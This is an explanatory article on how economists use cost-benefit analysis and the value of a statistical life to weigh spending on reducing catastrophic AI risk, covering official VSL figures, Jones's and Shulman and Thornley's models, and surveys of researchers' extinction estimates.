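# Cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic AI risk and the value of a statistical life

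## How economists put a money value on a risk of death

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's total gains and losses in money. Governments have long applied it to roads, medicines and air pollution. Since about 2023, several economists have applied it to catastrophic AI risk, the chance that artificial intelligence, through misuse or loss of human control, causes deaths on a scale from a large pandemic to human extinction. Most of this work is about how much a society should spend to make such a catastrophe less likely, and how large a chance of one it should accept in return for faster economic growth and longer lives.

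Both questions require a way to compare deaths with dollars. The standard one is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is about $10 million in the American papers on AI risk. The VSL summarises what people pay for very small cuts in their own risk of dying, not the price of a person, and this limits how far anyone can extend it.

### Gains, losses and the compensation test

Cost-benefit analysis values a benefit at what its recipients would pay to have it, called their willingness to pay (WTP). It values a cost at the worth of the resources the policy uses up, which people usually pay for through taxes or higher prices. According to *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a question-and-answer page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a policy passes if its total benefits exceed its total costs.

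Some people nearly always lose from a policy, so economists defend the cost-benefit rule with the hypothetical-compensation test, which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose a clean-air regulation is worth $60 to each of a million city residents and costs 10,000 factory owners and workers $3,000 each. The gains total $60 million and the losses $30 million. If each resident paid $30, the losers would be fully compensated and each resident would still be $30 better off. The regulation passes the test even if the residents never pay.

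The EPA acknowledges that the test ignores how gains and losses are distributed across people, and it treats the result as one input to a decision alongside ethics, enforceability and the law. WTP also depends on ability to pay, so a safety measure that protects rich people can score higher than an identical one that protects poor people, unless the analyst adjusts for this.

### From $100 payments to a statistical life

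If 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their chance of dying next year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million in total. The cut would prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) in this example is $10 million.

The value is called "statistical" because nobody in the group knows whose death the money prevents. The EPA stresses that the figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The agency once proposed replacing the term with "value of mortality risk reduction", because the older name suggests a choice between giving up money and being killed. It would have stated the figure per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so a VSL of $10 million would be $10 per micro-risk.

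Economists write the VSL as a rate of exchange between wealth and survival. Let p be a person's chance of dying this year and w their wealth. Let A(w) be the utility (wellbeing on a numerical scale) of being alive with wealth w, and D(w) the utility of dying and leaving w behind, which is zero for someone who cares nothing about heirs. Expected utility is then (1 − p) × A(w) + p × D(w). Cutting p slightly raises it in proportion to the gap A(w) − D(w). Taking a dollar away lowers it by the expected marginal utility of wealth, meaning the worth of one more dollar averaged over the two outcomes. The payment that exactly cancels the gain, per unit of risk, is:

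VSL = [A(w) − D(w)] / [(1 − p) × A′(w) + p × D′(w)]

where A′ and D′ are the marginal utilities of wealth in life and in death.

An extra dollar matters less to a richer person, so the denominator shrinks and the VSL rises with wealth. The formula gives the rate at which a person would trade money for a tiny change in risk, starting from their current wealth and risk, so the VSL becomes unreliable for large risks. For example, if someone pays $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, simple multiplication would have them pay $10 million to remove a certainty of death, and few people have $10 million.

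Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist whose models are central to the AI literature, uses a shorter form in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). It ignores heirs and the small value of p, and divides future lifetime utility by the marginal utility of consumption today. He then converts the dollar figure into years of consumption. American consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023, so $10 million is around 180 years of it. An average American of 40 has perhaps 40 years left, which makes each of those years worth four or five times what the person consumes in it, and more if later years count for less. This gap between the value of a year of life and the consumption in it is why the answers in the AI papers are so large.

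### Where the number comes from

The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* describes two ways to find out what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. The first is to observe choices in which they trade money against danger. If two jobs are identical except that one has an extra death per 10,000 workers each year and pays $1,000 more, the workers who take the riskier job behave as if their VSL were $10 million. Strictly, this measures willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take as compensation for bearing a risk. In theory, WTA is close to WTP when the risk is tiny. Purchases of smoke detectors and car safety options provide similar evidence. The second way is to survey people, offering them a hypothetical risk reduction at a price.

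Wage studies and surveys both have flaws. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many ways besides danger, and a wage study has to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of all the other differences. Survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. The UK government's manual for appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), calls survey answers "often biased or inconsistent" and permits surveys only where robust evidence from behaviour is missing.

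The EPA (2024) derives its default value of a statistical life from 26 estimates, 21 from labour markets and five from surveys, which range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. Much of this spread appears even within the work of single research teams. Moore and Viscusi (1988) appear twice, at $5.60 million and $16.35 million. Kniesner and Leeth (1991) found $1.34 million for the United States, $7.39 million for Australia and $17.02 million for Japan. The agency fits a statistical distribution to all 26 estimates and uses its mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. All five survey estimates are below that mean, the highest at $8.51 million, so the high labour-market estimates pull the average up.

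These studies date from 1974 to 1991, and the EPA acknowledges that they may reflect outdated preferences and that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error. It also warns about applying an estimate from one kind of risk to another. Workers have more choice over their jobs than over the air they breathe, and research on risk perception finds that people distinguish voluntary from involuntary risks, ordinary from catastrophic ones, and old from new. Studies generally find that voluntariness and control affect what people would pay, but their results differ on the direction and size of the effect. An AI catastrophe would be involuntary and new as well as catastrophic, and the evidence does not settle whether a VSL estimated from job risks is too high or too low for it.

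### Official values in 2026

American agencies each set their own value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation applies the method in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) to new price and income data each year. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) starts with estimates in 2013 dollars from a review of studies and adjusts them for inflation and real earnings, according to Kearsley (2026), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes its own figure in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*.

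| Body | Value per death averted | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 base year |
| US HHS, in Kearsley | $14.1 million (low $6.6 million, high $21.5 million) | deaths in 2026, 2025 dollars |
| US EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 dollars |
| UK HSE | £2.264 million, of which £1.694 million is human cost | 2025 prices |

The American figures are closer together than they look. The Department of Transportation used $12.5 million for a 2022 base year, which is within $2 million of the EPA's figure in 2022 dollars. The Department of Transportation and HHS both raise the value as the country gets richer, and HHS expects it to reach $15.6 million by 2035 in constant dollars. Yet agencies do not give richer Americans a higher value than poorer ones in the same year. The EPA's science advisers endorsed adjusting for income growth over time but rejected adjusting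 for income differences between people. The formula does not distinguish between these two adjustments, so treating them differently is an ethical choice.

Britain's figure is roughly a fifth of the American ones at recent exchange rates, and it includes £570,000 of financial costs such as lost output. Britons are less than five times poorer than Americans, so differences in method probably explain a good part of the gap. TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, a review by a British transport research company, traces the human-cost part of the country's road-casualty values to a WTP survey from 1999, while the EPA's set consists mostly of wage studies. British officials also call the value of a statistical life the "value of a prevented fatality".

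Some analyses need a value for a year of life, because a policy may lengthen lives without preventing a sudden death. HHS divides a VSL of $14.1 million by the discounted number of years a 40-year-old American can expect to live. That expectancy is 40.7 years, or 23.1 after discounting at 3% a year so that distant years count for less, which gives about $611,000 per year of life. At a 7% discount rate, the same VSL gives $1.03 million.

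The EPA now uses its figure less. Harvard Law School's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, on the ground that its earlier practice had conveyed "false precision and confidence". A hostile commentary, Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), describes the agency extending the approach to other pollutants and objects that its established methods already allowed for the uncertainty. The UK government manual argues more generally that leaving a risk of death unvalued amounts to valuing safety at zero. The same objection applies to refusing to put a number on AI risk because the number is too uncertain.

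### Airbags

In September 2026, the economist Justin Wolfers, who writes the newsletter Platypus Economics, used airbags as an example to introduce a discussion of AI. Federal law requires airbags in every new American car. They add several hundred dollars to the price of each car, about $6 billion a year in total, and prevent roughly 5,000 deaths, which works out to $1.2 million per life saved. At a VSL of $10 million, the 5,000 lives are worth $50 billion, more than eight times the cost.

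Airbags cost about $18 a year for each of some 340 million Americans and cut the average person's annual risk of death by around 1.5 in 100,000. A $10 million VSL implies that people would pay about $147 a year for that cut. The calculation is the same as in the $100 example but uses real numbers, and the risk is of the size that the wage studies measure.

At today's cost, airbags pass with any official American VSL, and at $10 million a life they would break even if they saved only 600 people a year. The choice of VSL would matter if airbags cost much more. Wolfers remarks that if they cost ten times as much, perhaps the law shouldn't require them. At that cost, $60 billion a year, they would fail with a VSL of $10 million but pass with the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, which values the lives saved at $71 billion.

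### From road deaths to human extinction

Richard Posner in 2004 and Jason Matheny in 2007 were early to apply this reasoning to human extinction. According to Jones, both used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid various existential risks. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck later worked out how the VSL applies to catastrophes more generally. Jones, who came to the subject from growth theory, argued in a 2016 paper that life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so a society may do best to slow or even stop a dangerous technology. In 2020 he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that Americans would give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid Covid-19 deaths, assuming the disease would kill 0.44% of the population.

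Jones's first paper on AI circulated in 2023 and appeared in a journal the next year. It weighs growth of 10% a year against a one-time risk that AI kills everyone, and finds that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers ordinary mortality. The 2025 paper takes AI's arrival as given and examines how much to spend on making it safer. It begins by valuing a 1% risk of death at $100,000 (1% of $10 million), so a person facing that risk should be willing to pay more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000) to remove it. This calculation counts only people now alive. Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, an AI developer. Wolfers discloses this and notes that both AI papers predate the move.

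The calculation is the same as for airbags, but the risk is much larger. A 1% chance of death is nearly 700 times the reduction in risk that airbags provide, and ten times the upper end (1 in 1,000 a year) of what the EPA describes as typical for its rules.

### The steps of an analysis

Manuals differ in detail, but the order of work in the UK government's is representative.

1. Describe the policy and the alternatives to it, including carrying on as now. A cost or a benefit is always a difference between two courses of action.
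2. Decide whose gains and losses count, which economists call standing, and for how long. British appraisals count UK residents, over 10 years for a regulation and 60 for infrastructure. Nuclear waste, vaccination and climate measures can get longer periods by agreement with the Treasury.
3. Estimate the effects, first in natural units such as deaths and then in money where the evidence allows. For airbags, crash records supply the deaths. No such records exist for an AI catastrophe, so the analyst has to judge how likely one is and how far the policy lowers that chance.
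4. Discount later effects. The British rate starts at 3.5% a year, but effects on life and health get 1.5%, because an extra year of life does not lose its worth as people grow richer. A death averted 30 years from now keeps about 64% of its value at the lower rate and 36% at the higher.
5. Compare the totals, either as benefits minus costs or as a ratio. The manual tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio falls below some threshold, since important benefits may have no money value.
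6. Vary the doubtful assumptions and find the switching value, the point at which the verdict flips. For airbags it was 600 lives a year. Working backwards in this way, or break-even analysis, is especially useful when nobody trusts the probabilities. The manual also cautions that ordinary ranges and confidence intervals often miss rare, extreme outcomes, and gives a pandemic as its example.
7. Work out who gains and who loses, and put that in front of the decision-maker next to the totals.

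## Defining the policy, the people counted and the risk it removes

An economist studying a policy to reduce catastrophic AI risk has to decide what to compare it with, whose deaths to count and how much of the risk it would remove. An airbag rule has an obvious alternative, the same cars on the same roads without airbags, but an AI policy does not. These three choices come before any money value, and they can change the answer far more than the gap between the EPA's VSL and the Department of Transportation's.

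### The question and its baseline

Every analysis needs a baseline, the world that would exist without the policy. In Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending, AI arrives regardless, so the baseline includes the risk and spending can only reduce it. In his earlier paper on whether to adopt advanced AI, the baseline is a world without it, and the risk is a cost of adoption.

Someone choosing a launch date compares launching AI now with launching it some years later, while someone assessing a regulation compares it with existing law plus whatever safety work companies would do anyway. If a developer would have tested its models for weapons knowledge without the rule, the benefits of those tests don't count as benefits of the rule.

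People would still die of ordinary causes in a world without AI. The economics blogger Smith (2026) writes in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* that without radical progress in extending life, a person's chance of dying within the next century is about 100%. Shulman and Thornley's projections in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* imply that 6.45% of Americans alive in 2025, about 21 million people, will die by 2035 of causes other than a global catastrophe. By their estimate, the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster over the same decade is about 1%, or some 3.3 million expected deaths.

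On those numbers, if AI prevented one in six ordinary deaths, it would save as many Americans as all three catastrophes are expected to kill. The comparison is less favourable to AI when measured in years of life, because ordinary deaths fall mostly on the old and a catastrophe kills people of every age. Ordinary deaths therefore matter a lot in deciding whether and when to adopt AI, but they mostly cancel out in deciding how much to spend on safety, because they appear on both sides of that comparison.

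The baseline also contains other catastrophes. Martin (2015) argues that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when a society faces several at once, such as nuclear terrorism, pandemics and climate change. Even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost, the society should not necessarily avert them all. Part of the reason is that large policies must be paid for from the same income. Suppose each of five dangers would justify giving up 15% of income if it were the only one. Paying 15% of the remaining income to avert each in turn would leave 44% of the original income. People that much poorer would value each remaining dollar far more than an analyst assessing one policy alone would assume.

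### Whose lives count

American analyses, like British ones, have mostly counted only the country's own people. Shulman and Thornley ask how strong the case for preventing catastrophes is when only those people count. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be terrible above all because it would prevent an enormous number of future people from living happy lives. Shulman and Thornley wrote partly in response to this argument.

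Shulman and Thornley object that many people reject this premise, and that it would justify imposing extreme costs on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. No democratic government could sustain such a policy. They aim to show that governments should spend much more than they do now even if future generations do not matter at all.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their probabilities come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The remaining 17% chance of at least one is equivalent to a constant risk of 1.85% per decade. At least five people in nine would die in such an event, so the average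 American's risk of dying in one is about 1% per decade, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Ord's 10% for AI is the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. People could survive some of these catastrophes, so treating the whole 10% as mass death overstates the deaths. However, the 10% also leaves out AI disasters that kill billions but from which humanity eventually recovers.

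The error matters less than it might seem, because a policy's value depends on how much it cuts the risk. Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms-control measures, and research on AI safety and governance. The costs total about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. They judge that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would lower each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 lives in expectation across 330 million people.

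They then choose assumptions unfavourable to their conclusion. They use the Department of Transportation's lowest VSL, $7 million, and discount at 7% a year as if the government paid everything at the start and the benefit came only at the end. The table compares the results with the $400 billion cost. The figure in the fourth row is half that in the third.

| Assumptions | Benefit |
|---|---|
| 0.1-point cut, $7 million VSL, 7% discounting | $646 billion |
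| The same, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion |
| 0.1-point cut, $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% discounting | $412 billion |
| The same at $50,000 per year of healthy life | $206 billion |
| 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million VSL, 3% discounting | $8.05 trillion |

If the package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, its benefits to Americans alive today justify its cost at any official VSL. It passes most narrowly at $100,000 per year of healthy life, and as a whole it fails at the $50,000 that American researchers often cite for medical treatments. Shulman and Thornley say the $50,000 figure has no particular normative significance and has never kept up with inflation or income growth. They believe many of the individual measures would pass even at that figure.

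AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the $320 billion, so the calculation mostly concerns pandemics. The 0.1-point reduction in risk comes from the whole package, which makes a break-even calculation for AI alone more informative. On the same pessimistic assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by about 1 in 65,000.

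Counting people in other countries greatly increases the total benefit. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of an event that kills 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation, fewer than 4% of them American. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the damage from carbon emissions. They also consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, it would fail a cost-benefit test for the United States alone, but a coalition of countries that split the cost should fund it.

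### Future people and the discount rate

Even when an analyst gives future people standing, discounting can reduce their weight to almost nothing. Shulman and Thornley list annual discount rates of 2% to 7% in American practice. A death averted 100 years from now has 14% of the weight of one averted today at a 2% rate, 5% at 3%, and about 0.1% at 7%. At 2%, averting a billion deaths 500 years from now has the same weight as averting about 50,000 today.

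Economists discount partly because money can earn a return and partly because people are impatient. Neither is an obvious reason to care less about a stranger's death in 2126 than about one in 2026. A third reason, that nobody may be around to benefit, applies to lives directly. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of the philosopher David Thorstad, describes discounting for this reason as the standard approach in economics. It cites the *Stern Review*, a British study of climate change that put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. If that were the only reason to discount, a death averted in 100 years would keep 90% of its weight, and all future years together would count as much as about 1,000 present ones, compared with about 50 at a 2% discount rate.

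Thorstad uses the same reasoning against longtermists who believe that extinction risk is high. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward* describes a simple model in which cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%. In this model, every century has the same value and the same risk, and the policy lowers the risk only in this century. With a 20% risk, people who get through this century can expect five centuries of value, including this one, so removing 10 percentage points of risk is worth half a century. With a 2% risk they can expect fifty, so removing one point is also worth half a century. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more percentage points but protects a shorter expected future. If each century is better than the last, mitigation is worth most when the risk is low.

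Much of the dispute is about how high the risk will be after this century. If the risk is 20% now but falls to 0.1% per century afterwards, survivors can expect 1,000 centuries, and removing the same 10 percentage points is worth 100 centuries instead of half of one. According to a *Summary* of another Thorstad paper, on the moral mathematics of existential risk, he broadly assumes that humanity is not in such a "time of perils". *Extinction risk and longtermism* concludes that his argument fails.

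Shulman and Thornley's argument does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. They would still count future people's interests, but only through what present citizens are willing to pay on their behalf. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors might rebuild after a catastrophe.

### How likely a catastrophe is

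Analysts of AI risk have no crash records, so they rely on surveys and individuals' estimates. A usable figure has to specify an event and a period. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled AI researchers on the subject since 2016. Its main question is how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and serious disempowerment of humanity, but it specifies no period.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The previous round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes as the largest survey of its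 kind, had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 answered this question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Two smaller polls from autumn 2026 do specify a time period. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a poll that the technology site Cybernews ran in early October. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports one by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

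| Who answered | Event | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023, in Kauk | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024, in Portfolio | The same | None given | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026, in Alliancy | A catastrophe caused by AI | This century | More than 40% gave at least 10% |
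| 50 Nordic researchers and experts, in Omni | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control | Before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some thought too little was known to say |

Without a date, the yearly risk depends on the period assumed. A 10% chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year, compared with 0.5% over 20 years and 1% over a decade. The mean of 18.3%, nearly twice the median, is a reasonable choice for estimating expected deaths, because the median doesn't reflect how high the high answers are.

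Catastrophic AI risk includes outcomes other than death. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and note that people could lose all influence over the future while surviving in material comfort. A VSL doesn't cover that loss because it values only changes in the risk of death. People often drop the distinction when they repeat researchers' estimates of the risk. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a programme from Washington State's public affairs network, TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the researchers' median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The 10% covers extinction and disempowerment together, so the chance of everyone dying must be lower unless respondents gave disempowerment no weight.

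Some individuals have estimated the chance of extinction alone within a set period. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, agreed that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) collects individual estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%, but the people who gave them don't all mean the same thing by "doom".

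Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, roughly ten times the researchers' 5%. People who attend a talk on AI risk are not a random sample, and the poll also used a different answer format and added the word "unimpeded". Interviews with laboratory staff have a similar sampling problem. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, one interviewee in a series published by the non-profit Palisade Research put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and the series' makers acknowledge that they found people through their own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. Even carefully selected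 groups disagree. Kauk notes that expert forecasters with strong track records and specialists in the field have differed by roughly a factor of ten.

AI Impacts defends its survey numbers in its *FAQ*. In 2023 it asked about extinction-like outcomes with four different questions, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, which is good evidence that optimists did not quit partway while pessimists stayed. We can infer little from it about the roughly nine in ten people who never replied to the latest invitation. AI Impacts suspects that researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its list.

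Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the wording of the extinction question inflates the danger. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, existential risk did not dominate the answers as headlines would suggest. A person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else, so the two results are compatible. But wording does change some answers a lot. In the latest AI Impacts round, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the even chance of every occupation being automated at 2098. Shulman and Thornley also mention a researcher's complaint that answers to an earlier round were implausibly sensitive to small changes of phrasing.

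Asking a chatbot does not avoid these problems. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo the published polls.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose estimating the probability of catastrophe from specific scenarios. They model this on the American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. For AI, one team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters working independently would attach probabilities and losses. The two groups would repeat the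 exercise as they learned more. As Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, this method can't supply scenarios that nobody has imagined. It would still help a cost-benefit analyst, because a rule acts on particular steps in a scenario, and a single overall probability doesn't show which steps those are.

### How much of the risk a policy removes

Safety spending is justified only if it reduces the risk, however large that risk is. The mitigable share, written φ, is the largest fraction of a risk that safety spending could remove. If the risk is 10% and the mitigable share is a fifth, the best possible programme removes 2 percentage points, and a realistic budget removes less. Jones has to assume a value for this share, because nobody has measured it.

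The share of risk removed also depends on the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Someone who is certain of that would see no value in small improvements to present methods and enormous value in a ban. Someone who puts the risk at 5% but thinks research could halve it has a much stronger reason to fund research. Two people who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can therefore disagree about the budget if they expect the policy to remove different shares of the risk.

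There is little evidence on how well safety spending works. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and vary in what we don't, and they claim that their package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. They call this a low bar, and it would remove about 5% of the risk they started with. Their preferred estimate of 0.5 points would remove 27%, which is much harder to accept without evidence. They base neither figure on a trial or a record of past successes, and they do not say how much of the cut would come from the AI work.

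Returns also diminish because measures overlap. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with invented numbers for engineered pathogens. In their example, there is a 10% chance that a pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, so the combined risk is 1%. Safer research practices would halve the first probability, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever is adopted second removes only 0.25. An analyst who added the two stand-alone effects would conclude that the measures remove the entire risk, when a quarter of it remains.

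Estimates of spending on reducing global catastrophic risk from AI are too old to serve as a baseline for 2026. Shulman and Thornley put it below $100 million a year, citing Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. Their proposed $10 billion over a decade, or $1 billion a year, would be at least ten times their figure for existing spending. More recently, Smith wrote in March that OpenAI was putting a lot of money into a foundation to study and prevent the risks of AI. Any total also depends on what counts as spending on risk reduction, since training a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions protects the public and also makes the model easier to sell. Uncertainty about current spending makes the effect of additional spending uncertain too, because the most useful projects may already have funding.

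### An AI-enabled pandemic

The same choices arise when a catastrophe kills many people but leaves most alive. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone uses AI to cause a pandemic that kills 1% of 340 million Americans. Such a pandemic would kill 3.4 million people, nearly three times the 1.2 million confirmed American deaths from Covid-19 that Shulman and Thornley cite. The expected toll is 3,400 deaths a year. A rule that removes a tenth of the risk would avert 340 expected deaths a year, worth $3.4 billion at $10 million each.

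An individual's risk of dying in this pandemic is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the rule cuts it by 1 in a million. That reduction is one micro-risk, worth $10 per person, so the example doesn't need to extend the wage evidence to human extinction.

The weak inputs are the probability of the pandemic and the assumption that the rule removes a tenth of the risk. If the rule costs $1 billion a year, it breaks even when it removes about 3% of a 1-in-1,000 risk, or a tenth of a 1-in-3,400 risk. The benefit is halved if the baseline includes developers' own safeguards and these would have achieved half of what the rule achieves. The rule then averts 170 deaths a year and is worth $1.7 billion. The benefit is larger if people worldwide have standing, meaning that their deaths count in the analysis. If the pandemic kills 1% of 8 billion people, the rule averts about 8,000 deaths a year instead of 340.

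The $3.4 billion also leaves out illness and lost output, which can be very large. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion in total. At that cost, the country should pay up to $32 billion a year to cut the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. They regard this calculation as better grounded than any forecast of human extinction, because analysts can start from the fact that pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have come about once a century. There is no such record for the added risk from AI, and the 1-in-1,000 figure used here is only an illustration.

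## Valuing a risk that could kill everyone

The VSL suits the pandemic rule above, which removes one micro-risk per person. The extinction risks that AI researchers discuss are much larger. A 10% chance of dying is 100,000 micro-risks, which would cost $1 million to remove at $10 each.

The multiplication fails because people pay for safety by consuming less, and each further dollar is harder to give up than the last. The VSL measures only the value of the first dollars. Giving up the first 1% of income might mean fewer restaurant meals, but for someone who has already given up half, the next 1% may come out of food or rent.

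### Why the price does not scale

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life, v(c), at about six times the average American's annual consumption. This is higher than the four or five times implied by his 2025 paper because the 2023 paper uses annual consumption of about $40,000 instead of $56,000.

To value larger risks he needs a utility function. He sets the utility of being dead at zero and considers several curvatures, written γ, which measure how fast extra consumption loses its worth. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, the utility of a year of life is:

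- Log utility (γ = 1): u(c) = 6 + log c
- γ = 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Both functions equal 6 at today's consumption, and a 1% increase from there adds about 0.01 to each, so both match the VSL for tiny risks. But as consumption grows, log utility rises without limit, while utility with γ = 2 never reaches 7.

Suppose everyone faces a one-time chance δ of dying now and can remove it by giving up a fraction x of consumption every year from then on. People who face the risk can expect utility of 6 × (1 − δ) a year, and people who pay get the utility of consuming 1 − x for certain. The most they would pay is the x that makes the two equal:

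- Log utility: 6 + log(1 − x) = 6(1 − δ), so x = 1 − e^(−6δ)
- γ = 2: 7 − 1/(1 − x) = 6(1 − δ), so x = 6δ / (1 + 6δ)

Straight multiplication gives x = 6δ. The table compares the three as shares of consumption.

| One-time risk removed | Straight multiplication | Log utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 120% | 70% | 54.5% |

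Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk is nearly right for a 1% risk. For a 10% risk, it overstates what people would pay by a third with log utility and by 60% with γ = 2. For a 20% risk, it implies they would pay more than they consume.

Multiplying the VSL by the change in risk gives a wrong answer when the change is large, but a large starting risk matters little by itself. If a safety programme lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, people would give up 6.4% of consumption for it with log utility and 6.2% with γ = 2, slightly more than they would give up to go from 1% to zero. They would give up more because they are less likely to be alive to bear the loss. An analyst can therefore use an ordinary VSL for a programme that removes one percentage point of a large risk, but not for a ban that would remove all of it.

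In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones's main example is a 1% risk, which he values at $100,000 a person. A 2026 Stanford Graduate School of Business article quotes him saying that a 1% probability is enough to justify economically large action, and that nobody has to believe the probability is 90%. Spread over 40 years, $100,000 is $2,500 a year, or about 6% of $40,000, so the multiplication holds.

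The $100,000 figure doesn't hold if people have to pay quickly, because it is two and a half times what the average person consumes in a year. With 40 years of equal consumption ahead and no discounting, people would give up 91% of one year's consumption with log utility, or 71% with γ = 2, to remove a 1% risk. One person can borrow to spread the payment over time, but the whole world has nobody else to borrow from. It can, however, invest less for a while.

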